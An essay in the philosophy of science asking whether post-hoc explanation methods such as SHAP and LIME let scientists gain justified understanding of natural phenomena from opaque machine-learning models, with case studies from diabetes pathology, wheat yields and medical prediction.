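# Mediated Understanding in Machine-Learning Science: Whether Post-hoc Explanations Can Connect Models to Human Knowledge

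## Opaque models in science and what it is to explain one

A post-hoc explanation is an account of what a trained machine-learning model does, produced by a separate procedure after training. Scientists now use these explanations to learn about nature as well as about software. They train a model on data about some phenomenon, check that it predicts well, use an explanation method to find which features of the data its predictions depend on, and publish a conclusion about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, cite examples from neuroscience, physics, biochemistry, economics, medicine, the earth sciences and sociology. Philosophers disagree about how much the practice can establish.

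*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes a study of human pancreas tissue by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in stained tissue sections and used explanation methods to see what the predictions drew on. Most thinking about the disease centres on the β-cells, which make insulin, but the best model drew more on other cell types and on nerve tissue. The group also found that the islets (clusters of hormone-producing cells) sat closer to fat cells in diabetic patients, and suggested that signals from the fat might affect the islets. The model only turns an image into a prediction, so this suggestion about a mechanism in the body needs some further argument to support it.

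### From the phenomenon to the explanation

It helps to have letters for the things involved. Let f be the phenomenon, the real process that links inputs (the state of a tissue, say) to outcomes (disease or none). Nobody can write f down. Scientists have a sample of inputs with their outcomes, and training searches a large family of functions for one, h, that fits the sample. They usually hold back part of the data, to see whether h also predicts cases that played no part in its training. An explanation method then takes h and returns e, a simplified account of it. Oh and Jin draw this as a chain,

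f ← h ← e

in which each arrow runs from the thing that approximates to the thing it approximates. People often call both h and e "models", which Oh and Jin think misleading, since h is a model of the phenomenon and e is only a model of h.

Some models need no separate explanation e. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, separate post-hoc techniques, which analyse an existing model, from intrinsic ones, which build constraints into the model. A model that is interpretable by design might be a shallow decision tree or a linear equation with a few terms. People read h itself, so the chain from model to human knowledge has one link instead of two. Oh holds that the constraints may make h less capable, because a less constrained model can capture more complicated relationships. Critics of post-hoc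 methods doubt that this loss usually occurs.

Each link has its own standard. Reliability is how well the predictions of h match the outcomes of f, and it always holds only over a certain range of inputs. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) describes a neural network that replaced part of a climate model. The network was very accurate on its test data but failed once the sea surface warmed by more than 4 kelvin, which was beyond anything in its training data.

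Faithfulness is how well e matches what h does. Suppose the hospital that treats most of the diabetic patients stains its slides a little darker, and h's predictions depend on that darkness. An explanation that highlights the darkness is faithful, while one that highlights the islets is unfaithful, even if it looks more sensible to a biologist. h may still be reliable as long as new slides keep coming from the same hospitals.

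### How an attribution method works

Many post-hoc methods give each input feature a number, called an attribution, for its share in the model's output. SHAP, a widely used method, is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between h's prediction for one case and its average prediction.

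Suppose a model predicts the yield of a wheat field from rainfall and soil nitrogen. Its average prediction is 5 tonnes per hectare, and it predicts 8 for one wet, well-fertilised field, so the method has to divide a difference of 3 tonnes between the two inputs. Knowing the rainfall alone would move the prediction from 5 to 6, and knowing the nitrogen alone would move it from 5 to 5.5. If rainfall enters first, it gets credit for 1 tonne and nitrogen for the other 2. If nitrogen enters first, it gets 0.5 and rainfall gets 2.5. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the method averages them, which gives 1.75 tonnes to rainfall and 1.25 to nitrogen. These add up to the 3-tonne difference, as the method requires.

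With n features there are n! possible orders, and the value for feature i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders [ v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i) ]

where v(S) is the prediction to expect from h when only the features in the set S are known. Ten features already have 3,628,800 orders, so software samples them or takes shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

A trained model generally cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so to compute v the method fills the gaps with values from other cases and averages the results. If it draws nitrogen levels without regard to the rainfall, it may give h combinations of rainfall and nitrogen that no real field has. If it draws only levels that occur with the known rainfall, it avoids this problem, but then a feature that h does not use can get credit because it is correlated with one that h does use. Either way, the 1.75 tonnes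 is a share of a prediction, and it does not establish whether more rain would have grown more wheat.

Two other methods that come up often are saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image according to how much they matter to the output, and counterfactual explanations, which give a small change to the input that would have led h to a different output.

### Opacity

People resort to such methods because they cannot follow how h gets from input to output. The usual definition of this epistemic opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity is therefore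 relative to a person. For example, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to be relevant. But Humphreys holds that the computations in most simulations are too fast and intricate for any human or group of humans to reproduce or understand in practice.

Humphreys was writing about computer simulation. Buijsman and Durán apply his definition to machine learning, where training automatically adjusts millions of weights, or trillions in the largest networks. They also point out a difference that seems to me at least as important as the number of weights.

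A climate simulation is also opaque, but people wrote the equations it solves, which include terms for temperature and pressure. In most scientific uses of a neural network, no part of h explicitly represents a physical quantity. Neuroscience may be an exception, since one can treat artificial neurons as idealised versions of real ones. Oh sets aside proprietary systems, whose workings are kept secret, because h is opaque even to a researcher who has all its weights.

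### Knowing, explaining, understanding

What scientists want from an explanation e is harder to define, and an example from outside machine learning helps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* uses the example of a house that burnt down. Someone can know that it burnt down without knowing why. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz 2024) uses a working definition in which an explanation answers a why-question. Here, the answer is that the house burnt down because of faulty wiring. Understanding why takes more than having the right answer. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a child who learns from a parent that the wiring caused the fire, but who doesn't understand why the house burnt down because the child has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

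Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that complexity does not make a network less explainable, because explaining something is different from making it understood. A valid deduction stays valid when premises are added, so on their view a full derivation of one output from the weights would still explain the output, though nobody could understand it. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand, which is a fair description of what a post-hoc method is for.

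Others use the words differently. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) count highlighted features as an explanation only when someone adds knowledge of the subject and a specific question. Gambhir and colleagues likewise reserve "explainability" for the step that connects a model to existing science. By these standards, e alone may explain nothing about nature, so it is safest to read e as an account of the model only.

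Understanding *of* the model means grasping how h works, while understanding *with* the model means using h to grasp something about f. Räz distinguishes the two by what one wants to explain. In the first case, it is the model, its predictions or its training. In the second, it is the data or the system in the world, and the model is part of the explanation. The diabetes researchers wanted the second kind of understanding.

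They might settle for a weaker kind of understanding. In a 2016 survey that Oh and Jin draw on, Christoph Baumberger, Claus Beisbart and Georg Brun describe "objectual" understanding, which is of a whole domain of things. It typically requires some knowledge of the domain and a grasp of how its items connect, but the connections may be only logical or probabilistic. Someone who has mastered a biological classification understands something about species without being able to explain why any of them exists. Buijsman and Durán report that Räz and Beisbart think machine learning can provide some objectual understanding simply by establishing correlations.

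Philosophers disagree about whether objectual understanding is independent of explanatory understanding. Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, argues that neither reduces to the other and that neither is a form of knowledge. Khalifa (2013), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, proposes a way to reduce the objectual kind to the explanatory kind. If Khalifa is right, a table of correlations without any explanation is probably a poorer substitute for one than it seems.

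### Instruments that scientists already trust

Scientists learned about the world through intermediaries long before they had neural networks. In *Models as Mediators* (1999), Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison argued that scientific models are partly independent of both theory and the world, and that this independence lets scientists use them as instruments of investigation. A trained network fits this description only in part. It is about as independent of theory as a model can be, because nobody derives it from one. But it depends very closely on its data, so oddities in how people collected the data can end up in the network.

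Physical instruments make a more demanding comparison. Humphreys notes a long-standing question about whether users must know what happens between an instrument's input and its display in order to know that the display is accurate. Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), thinks they don't need to. Hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist, but they use microscopes very well. Hacking also describes a microscope whose images of molecules everyone first attributed to absorption. When the theory later changed to diffraction, people went on trusting the same images.

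Scientists did not always trust the microscope. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow one in the laboratory, which was reasonable given the lenses of the day. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were still debating whether certain globules, which were in fact artifacts of the instrument, were part of living matter.

Hacking's main example of how to settle such a question comes from blood platelets, in which an electron microscope shows small dots. Richard Skaer, Hacking's mentor in the laboratory, expected to prove that the dots were artefacts. The test used slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares, so that the same spot could be found again. The slices were photographed under an electron microscope, then stained with a fluorescent dye and photographed under a fluorescence microscope. The same dots appeared in the same arrangement in the same squares. Electron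 transmission and fluorescence are physical processes with almost nothing in common, and Hacking thinks it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false pattern. Skaer gave up the artefact theory within five minutes of looking at the pictures, although no one knew what the dots were.

Hacking has other grounds besides agreement. Biologists can interfere with what they see, for instance by injecting fluid into one part of a cell with a fine glass needle. They can look at something whose structure they already know, such as the lettered grid, which its makers draw large in ink and then shrink photographically. They have learned to remove or disregard many artefacts, and biochemistry confirms that the structures they see have distinct chemical properties. Understanding the physics of the instrument also counts, but relatively little.

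If Hacking is right about that last point, the opacity of h does not by itself disqualify it. An explanation method would still have to meet the other grounds, and some of them are easy to meet. The counterpart of the lettered grid is a simulation in which researchers invent an f, generate data from it, train h on the data and check whether e recovers what they put in. This is a good test of the method, though real tissue may not behave much like the simulated tissue.

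Agreement is a harder case. SHAP and saliency mapping are different procedures, so when they pick out the same feature, there is less reason to suspect that it is an artifact of either one. But both analyze the same model, h. If h has learned to rely on the darkness of the slides, two faithful methods will both pick out darkness. Agreement of Skaer's kind about f would require a separate way of examining the tissue, such as another measuring technique or a biochemical assay. Training a second model on the same slides would not be enough, since it could learn to rely on the same darkness.

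Hacking also requires contact with the specimen. A micrograph is a map of interactions between the specimen and the radiation that forms the image, whereas an accurate painting of a cell is only a drawing. Norton, in *Experience generalized*, similarly argues that experience gets its authority from an unbroken physical connection to the thing observed, whether or not that connection includes human senses. The measurements used to train h had such a connection, but computing e adds no new one.

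Intervening on a model likewise differs from intervening on what it models. Anyone can change an input to h and watch the prediction move, and this is good evidence about h. Hacking's needle went into the cell itself, so a comparable intervention would alter the feature that e picks out in living tissue, or in an animal, to see whether the disease changes with it.

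## The argument that understanding is mediated

Computing an explanation adds no new empirical evidence about nature, but researchers can use the explanation and get their evidence at another stage. Oh defends post-hoc methods on roughly this ground. Critics mostly judge an explanation e by how well it matches the model h. Oh thinks that in science the relation between e and the phenomenon f matters more, because scientists depend more on e to see what h has captured about f as models become harder to interpret.

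Oh's thesis of mediated understanding is that scientific understanding comes from the interaction of the model's behaviour, explanation methods, domain knowledge (what specialists already know about the subject) and empirical validation. Oh holds that direct access to the model's inner workings is neither necessary nor sufficient for this understanding. That it is not sufficient seems hard to deny, since someone could read every weight in a network trained on pancreas slides and learn nothing about the pancreas.

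### The two directions of the cycle

Suppose a model predicts wheat yields from rainfall, soil nitrogen and the distance to the nearest hedge. An attribution method attributes a surprisingly large share of the predictions to hedge distance, and the predicted yields are higher for fields near a hedge. An agronomist suggests that hedges shelter the crop from wind. Because e contains nothing about wind, this is a new hypothesis about f, and the team tests it by putting up windbreaks beside randomly chosen fields. If the sheltered fields yield no more than the others, the hypothesis fails, even if e described h perfectly. The example follows Oh's direction from model to phenomenon, in which the method shows a pattern in h, the pattern tentatively suggests a hypothesis, and a test decides whether the hypothesis holds.

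In the other direction, from phenomenon to model, researchers use domain knowledge to select and refine the method. Suppose the agronomists know that local farmers spread more nitrogen where the rain is dependable. They then have a reason to choose a method that preserves that relationship when it fills in missing values. Researchers can also use test results. If the windbreak trial fails, the team can go back to h with a narrower question, perhaps whether the hedge matters only on farms that used to keep cattle, where the hedged fields were once pasture and have richer soil.

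Researchers also use domain knowledge before they have a model. Oh follows the philosopher Mel Andrews in arguing that no data are free of theory, since someone has to decide what to measure and how. The pancreas researchers, for instance, had to choose which parts of the tissue to stain.

Oh argues that even explanations that look bad can be useful. If e shows that h depends on something absurd, such as the darkness of a slide, the researchers have learned about a flaw in the model or the data. An explanation of a single prediction, which critics call incomplete, may reveal an unusual case that an average over all cases would hide.

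### Where the justification comes in

Oh does not number the steps of the argument, but it seems to go like this:

1. The model h approximates f well.
2. A suitable post-hoc method brings out patterns in what h relies on, though imperfectly.
3. These patterns suggest hypotheses about f that a test could refute.
4. Researchers test the hypotheses, then use the results and their domain knowledge to correct the method and to choose what to examine next.
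5. Such a cycle of hypothesis, test and refinement is the essence of scientific inquiry, and it justifies the beliefs that come out of it.
6. **So** post-hoc explanations that play a part in such a cycle give justified understanding of f.

Premises 2 to 4 describe how people get ideas and check them. The step from 5 to 6 introduces the claim to justification. Oh writes that the two-way process "provides epistemic justification because" the methods not only describe h but also play an active part in generating and testing hypotheses and refining what people know.

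But something can help produce a justified belief without supplying any of the justification. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea for benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists have since tested the idea and accept it, but they don't count the daydream as evidence.

On a modest reading, then, the conclusion is only that beliefs which survive testing are justified and that some of them came from the explanation e. That is surely true, but a daydream can also suggest a belief that survives testing. For e to contribute more than a daydream does, its pointing to hedges must be some reason to think that hedges matter, even before anyone builds a windbreak to test the idea.

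One of the materials Oh has for this more ambitious claim is Juan Durán's computational reliabilism, on which people can have good grounds for a belief because a reliable process produced it, even if they cannot say how the process works. Reliability here would mean a track record of how often hypotheses from post-hoc explanations survive testing, compared with the ones specialists would have thought of anyway. Oh gives no such record. It might be good, and it ought to improve as test results refine the methods, but the cycle alone doesn't guarantee that.

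### Assumptions, limits and the earlier version

Oh sets aside proprietary systems and leaves generative models for other work. Oh's assumptions include premise 1, that h approximates f well, and that the learning is supervised, meaning h learned from examples labelled with the right outcome.

Premise 1 takes a good deal for granted, since a network that relies on the darkness of slides can pass for a good approximation.

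Oh first presented the view as "Computational Interpretabilism" in *Position*, a paper for a workshop at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. That version began from a comparison with human experts, who often perform well and then give inaccurate accounts of how they did it. The October 2025 revision drops the name and moves the comparison to its last pages. It also replaces a brief sketch of a medical diagnosis system with the pancreas study and removes an appendix on how the cycle differs between fields.

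In the appendix, Oh addressed the fair worry that mediation might work only where there is already plenty of theory. Oh's example of a model built with a lot of theory was AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Explanation methods can check whether such a model follows the principles its builders intended. Where builders used little theory, the same methods can uncover assumptions hidden in the choice of data. Oh thought the methods equally valid in both settings, which seems optimistic, since with little theory there is also less to check an explanation against.

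The revision also changes, less visibly, the assumption about the methods. In 2024 Oh assumed that the methods match h imperfectly but better than chance, and expressly excluded those that do no better than random attribution. Researchers can check this assumption without knowing anything about f. The revision instead assumes that validated methods, designed for a particular task and embedded in scientific practice, can provide testable insights that advance scientific understanding. This is very close to the conclusion in step 6, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the assumption too.

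The older assumption makes for a better argument, but one that may cover less of scientific practice. Oh cites a proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that popular attribution methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how some models behave. They also found that methods built for a specific task can do much better. If scientists mostly use the popular methods, an argument that excludes methods no better than chance may leave out part of the practice it was meant to defend.

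Oh is more open about the paper's limits in the revision. Oh admits to relying mainly on a single case study, and says that unsupervised learning, reinforcement learning and generative models may need a different treatment. Most seriously, Oh admits to having no measurable criteria for bounded factivity, the framework's second principle. In 2024 Oh had written that access to the insides of an AI system lets researchers specify the bounds precisely. In the revision, Oh leaves the question of what bounds would be sufficient to future work.

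### The factivity dilemma

Factivity is the requirement that an explanation, or the content of an understanding, be true. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) describe the problem this requirement creates for deep neural networks. A fully accurate account of such a network is as complicated as the network, so nobody can use it. A simple account is partly false, which makes it puzzling how it could help anyone. Beisbart and Räz cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that explanations of these models must be wrong because a completely correct one would duplicate the model. Oh adds some mathematical support by noting that, for most non-trivial models, finding an explanation that is both readable and exact is computationally intractable.

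Beisbart and Räz suggest requiring explanations, but not understanding, to be true. They would admit that nobody can yet explain how deep networks work, but still allow that simplified models give people a moderate understanding of them. They also report the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig's point that researchers who use a partly false model need not believe anything false, as long as they are aware of how it goes wrong.

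This solution is not open to those who, like Khalifa, think that understanding something is knowing an explanation of it, or coming close to that. They can't require explanations to be true without requiring the same of understanding. Beisbart and Räz say that they must either give up factivity for both or argue that idealised models can satisfy it.

Oh adopts the solution but draws a different distinction. Beisbart and Räz distinguish explaining a network from understanding it, whereas Oh distinguishes accounts of the model, which should aim at the facts, from understanding of the phenomenon, which may require less factual accuracy. Saying that a simplified e can give some understanding of h is different from saying that it can give some understanding of f, and the dilemma as Beisbart and Räz state it concerns only h.

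Oh uses "bounded factivity" to mean truth within explicitly acknowledged limits and simplifications. In the 2024 version, Oh compares it to Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and brainpower sensibly settle for a good enough option. Likewise, an explanation need not be perfect if its users know where it departs from the truth, can check it against testable predictions, and know when it applies.

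Oh also replies to those who prefer models that are interpretable by design. Such a model itself simplifies f, so someone who accepts it as close enough to the world should not reject e merely because e simplifies h.

This answers a critic who objects to approximation as such. But the reader of an interpretable model has to worry only about the gap between that model and f, while the reader of e has to worry about the gap between e and h as well as the gap between h and f. Suppose the outcomes are yes or no, e agrees with h in 85 cases out of 100, and h agrees with f in 90. These figures do not determine how often e agrees with f. It could be in as many as 95 cases, if e's departures from h correct all of h's mistakes, or in as few as 75, if they all fall on cases that h got right.

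### Whether a falsehood can carry understanding

Bounded factivity depends on the idea that an account can be partly false and still give understanding. The best-known defender of this idea is Catherine Elgin, who calls such accounts "felicitous falsehoods". In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that scientists not only may but *ought* to leave things out of a model, because too much information hides the patterns that matter, and many real regularities show up only under idealising assumptions. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she says that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models to understand the patterns of fluid dynamics.

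Elgin accepts only some falsehoods. For her, understanding is a connected network of commitments that is grounded in fact and responsive to evidence, though not everything in it is true. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, quotes her conditions for a model to be "true enough". It may be approximately true, depart from the truth only in irrelevant ways, or fail only in cases that nobody cares about. Whether a model is true enough depends on its purpose. An underground map that gets the distances between stations wrong is still a good map for passengers if it shows the right lines, stations and interchanges.

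Páez concludes that people who work with opaque models should aim directly at understanding instead of looking for explanations in the traditional sense, which requires truth. Newtonian physics is strictly false, but it would be strange to say that an engineer who uses it to investigate a collapsed bridge cannot understand why the bridge fell. The simplified models that Páez recommends must still be as faithful as possible to the original model, with their limitations fully disclosed.

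Factivists accept the examples but dispute what they show. Lawler (2019), in *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, presents an "extraction view" on which a falsehood can enable people to understand something without being part of what they understand. A student who uses the ideal gas law pretends that molecules don't interact, but comes to understand the truth that their interactions hardly matter in a thin, warm gas. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, similarly argue that the false parts of an idealisation offer only convenience, and that any epistemic value comes from its true parts. Even Elgin can be read, in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, as giving the falsehoods only instrumental value.

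The dispute may matter less for Oh's purposes than it seems to. If Lawler is right, scientists must be able to extract a truth from e, and if Elgin is right, e must be true enough for what they want to do with it. In either case, the false parts of e must not affect the conclusion, and someone needs a reason to believe that they don't.

### The charge of rationalisation

Some critics think post-hoc explanations inherently fail this condition. Boris Babic and colleagues say these explanations provide "ersatz understanding", a plausible story about an output that need not be connected to how the model arrived at it. Fleisher (2022) answers them in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, using LIME, another common explanation method.

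To explain one output, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by greying out patches of a photograph. It runs h on each copy and fits a simple linear equation to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. LIME reports the features with the largest coefficients as important.

The critics argue that the equation probably gives no significant understanding of h, because it doesn't compute what h computes and its predictions don't always agree with those of h. Fleisher grants both facts but rejects the inference, because successful scientific models have the same two defects. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted, and its predictions are only roughly right. To explain why vampire bats share blood with unlucky neighbours, biologists use a model in which the bats reproduce asexually and their population is infinite.

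According to Fleisher, idealisations of this kind and those in LIME help in three ways. They make a model simple enough to grasp. They show which factors make no difference, as when the gas law sets the effect of interactions to zero or LIME greys out the background of a picture. They also set aside some real influences to bring out others. The bat model leaves out the chance effects of sexual reproduction, and LIME leaves out the effect of large changes to the input to show the effect of small ones.

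Fleisher's best evidence is a case where LIME plainly worked. A classifier seemed good at telling wolves from huskies, but LIME showed that it depended on the snow in the background. LIME's linear equation misdescribed the classifier's computation, but the developers learned something true and important from it.

However, the three benefits do not separate good explanations from bad ones. If LIME greys out a region that h does use, the resulting picture is just as simple and draws attention away from that region just as effectively. Fleisher largely concedes this, since the benefits indicate a genuine idealisation only in a model that also succeeds by the usual scientific standards, such as accuracy and predictive power. Fleisher also admits that current methods may often fall short. LIME and SHAP can rank different features as the most important for the same output, and an adversary can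 design a model that fools some of the methods. The reply therefore refutes the claim that post-hoc explanations *cannot* give understanding, but leaves open whether a particular one does. It also addresses only the understanding of h, not of f.

### Known and unknown errors

The gas law is a flattering comparison for another reason. Physicists know how wrong it is. The ratio PV/nRT (pressure times volume, divided by the amount of gas times the gas constant times temperature) equals 1 in an ideal gas. For a real gas

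PV/nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

where B, C and so on depend on the temperature and on the gas. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, B is about −0.12 litres per mole. At ordinary atmospheric pressure there is about 0.04 mole in each litre, so the first correction comes to roughly −0.005. The real pressure is half a percent lower than the law predicts, because the molecules attract one another. At ten times the density it is about 5 percent lower. A physicist can therefore tell in advance which way the error goes, how large it will be and when to switch to a better equation.

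Some errors in an attribution are nearly as easy to measure. When SHAP software uses a sample of the orders, standard statistical methods can estimate the likely size of the error, and a larger sample reduces it. It is also easy to count how often LIME's equation agrees with h on the altered copies.

The more worrying error is naming the wrong feature. Suppose that darkness and nerve density rise and fall together in a set of slides, and that h uses only darkness. An equation that uses only nerve density could still agree with h on every slide, so the agreement rate would not reveal the mistake. The error also has no known direction, since a method may attribute all, half or none of h's output to the unused feature.

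In fairness to Oh, this error often could be measured but has not been. Anyone with access to h can run it as many times as they like, which is not possible with a human expert or a pancreas. For example, they could darken the slides without changing the nerves and see what h predicts. But someone has to run such tests, and acknowledging in general that explanations are approximate does not replace them.

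### Telling an idealisation from a deception

An error can be harmful even when everyone knows about it. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution from RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, the modellers treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the simplification.

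The case is awkward for bounded factivity as Oh defines it. The 5-kilometre limit was a deliberate and explicit simplification, but it changed the answer to the question people were using the model to settle, which was how much each polluter contributed. A simplification therefore has to be both acknowledged and harmless for the purpose at hand.

Sullivan proposes to examine explanation methods in stages: what the explanation is for, what kind of idealisation it involves, what ideals govern that kind, what rule could test whether a method meets them, and whether the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. As a working hypothesis, Sullivan treats the methods as minimalist idealisations, which may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law qualifies where the gas is thin and warm. Sullivan then considers three rules for testing an explanation:

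- *Map*: e(x) = h(x) for every input x.
- *Elimination*: h(X − Y) = h(X), where X is the full set of features and Y is any set of features that e marks as irrelevant. Taking them away leaves the output of h unchanged.
- *Prob*: for every x, the probability that one of the other rules holds is above some threshold t.

The equation that uses only nerve density passes *map* on the slides because its outputs match. It fails *elimination* because it marks darkness as irrelevant, although h would give different outputs without darkness. Sullivan suspects that an explanation may have to satisfy both rules, and knows of no experimental test that captures *elimination*. Such a test is difficult partly because the tester, like SHAP, has to replace a missing input with something, and the result may depend on the replacement.

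LIME and SHAP fail by these standards. Sullivan cites a test in which the best method agreed with the model only about 85 percent of the time, and LIME often scored lower. Sullivan also doubts that even a threshold of 0.8 would show that an explanation had found the real causes of an output. Other researchers have built models in which the two methods failed to reveal the most important feature.

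The verdict is a little harsh. A strict reading of *map* would also rule out the ideal gas law, which is off by half a percent for carbon dioxide at everyday temperature and pressure. The gas law is acceptable because it is used with a tolerance, and explanation methods could have tolerances too if people worked out how much error a given purpose allows.

Sullivan offers a possible solution. Chemists use two theories of bonding with incompatible assumptions because each captures something the other misses. Researchers could likewise use LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations together and expect less of each. They would need a rule for what to do when the methods conflict, which they currently lack. Sullivan also warns against calling a method a new kind of idealisation without saying what makes that kind legitimate, and "bounded" could become a label used in this way.

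### What a stated bound would contain

A useful bound for the wheat model might read as follows. The attributions describe h, not the crop. They hold for fields with between 400 and 800 millimetres of rain a year. In 95% of fields, replacing the value of any feature that e ignores with the value from a similar field changes the prediction by less than 0.2 tonnes per hectare. The exceptions are mostly on sandy soil, where nobody should use e.

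The numbers are invented, but most of the items are requirements found in the sources. Sullivan wants the purpose stated first. Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues call for the range and the places of failure, and Páez follows them in saying that users must know where a simplified model is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. The swapping test is *elimination* with a tolerance and a probability added. Users also have to know about the bound. Sullivan thinks the gas law succeeds largely because the people who use it know enough physics to see where the idealisation lies. A biologist looking at a saliency map may not know enough about h to do the same.

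All of this bounds the error of e as an account of h. Sullivan points out that a distortion that is harmless when the question is about the model can invalidate an answer about the world. An explanation that ignores how rainfall and nitrogen depend on each other may describe h quite well, especially if h ignores it too, but it may be useless to a farmer who wants to know what extra nitrogen would do. A bound on the error of e as an account of f would have to include the error of h over the same range of fields and draw on evidence of what happens to real wheat when one of the inputs changes.

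## The view that evidence linking model to world matters more than opacity

If only evidence about real wheat can settle what extra nitrogen would do, then the model's opacity may matter less than people think. Sullivan (2022) defends a general version of this idea in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. Philosophers of science often hold that simple models give more understanding than complex ones, so it is puzzling that so many scientists are turning to deep neural networks, which put many layers of calculation between input and output. Sullivan thinks the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity or opacity.

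### Schelling's checkerboard

The argument starts from a model so simple that its inventor, the economist Thomas Schelling, ran it with coins. In 1971 he asked whether residents' preferences about their neighbours could be enough to segregate a city. In the model, two types of coin are scattered over a checkerboard, with some squares left empty. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. This repeats until no coin has to move.

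Under this mild rule, a coin with eight neighbours moves only if two or fewer of them are of its own type. Every coin could therefore remain in a local minority, but the board still ends up segregated. One reason is that when a coin moves away, nearby coins of the same type lose a matching neighbour, which may push them below 30% too.

How much someone needs to know about Schelling's model depends on what they want to explain. To explain how the model works, they need only the rule for moving the coins. To explain how segregation *could* arise without institutional racism, they also have to say that the coins stand for people of different races and the empty squares for vacant homes. Schelling had this second kind of explanation, called a how-possibly explanation, in 1971.

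To turn Schelling's checkerboard model from a how-possibly explanation of segregation into a how-actually one, researchers need evidence that real people move for the reason the model assumes. Schelling had no such evidence, and William Clark's tests provided some limited evidence about twenty years later. If researchers had found instead that institutional racism caused all real segregation, the model would have been just as easy to understand, but it would not have explained segregation in any actual city.

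Sullivan adds that the evidence does not make the model redundant. A survey can show that people have mild preferences about their neighbours, but a model like the checkerboard is needed to show why these would produce such a stark pattern.

### What can stay hidden

Sullivan next argues that people can understand a phenomenon with a model while some of the model's workings stay hidden. The example is the factorial, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A recursive program treats 4! as 4 × 3!, then 3! as 3 × 2!, and so on down to 1, and then carries out the stored multiplications. An iterative program keeps a running product (1, 2, 6, 24). A climate scientist whose model uses factorials does not need to know which program the computer runs. The difference would matter only for a question about the program itself, such as how to inspect the calculation halfway through, which is easier with the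 iterative version.

Likewise, nobody has to know which programming language a simulation of the checkerboard uses, or where a particular coin ends up.

Opacity is acceptable only up to a point, however, and that point depends on what the user already knows. Someone who knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out could not use the model to explain anything. Similarly, a person who knows what factorials are can use a sealed box that computes them without opening it, but the box is no help to someone who has never heard of factorials.

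Sullivan places deep networks within this limit. Modellers choose the data, the number of layers and the function each unit applies. They know how training corrects errors, and they test the result on new cases. They can't interpret the individual weights, but saliency maps and similar methods give them a rough idea of what the model relies on. Such methods can reveal, for example, that a classifier meant to recognise tanks depends on the time of day.

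So the user does need to know what task h performs, how its builders trained and tested it, and roughly which features its outputs depend on. Sullivan does not say exactly how detailed the knowledge of these features must be, and much of the later debate is about this question.

### Three networks, equally opaque

The main evidence for the claim about deep networks is a comparison of three networks that Sullivan takes to be about equally opaque but very different in their links to the world.

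Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York built Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from medical records. They trained it on the records of over 700,000 patients and tested its predictions of 78 medical problems on 76,214 of those patients. It was 15% more accurate than earlier methods, and it did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Joel Dudley, one of its builders, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

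Sullivan allows that Deep Patient shows how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from records alone, but it does not show why anyone develops schizophrenia. The model's trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which ought to have been easy to predict, also suggests a reason for caution. The researchers guessed that because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, having had the test does little to distinguish patients who are ill. If that is right, the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the diseases themselves. Clinical trials, long-term studies or further statistical models could reduce the uncertainty about what it tracks.

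The second network classifies photographs of moles, and its makers reported that it outperformed dermatologists at recognising melanoma. The link between model and world is much stronger here, because doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help people understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The network's scope is limited, though, because its makers trained it mainly on white skin.

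A network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained on photographs from dating sites is at the other extreme. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it could tell which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they also noted that the network picked up on grooming and on how people pose for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb, so its accurate predictions explained nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

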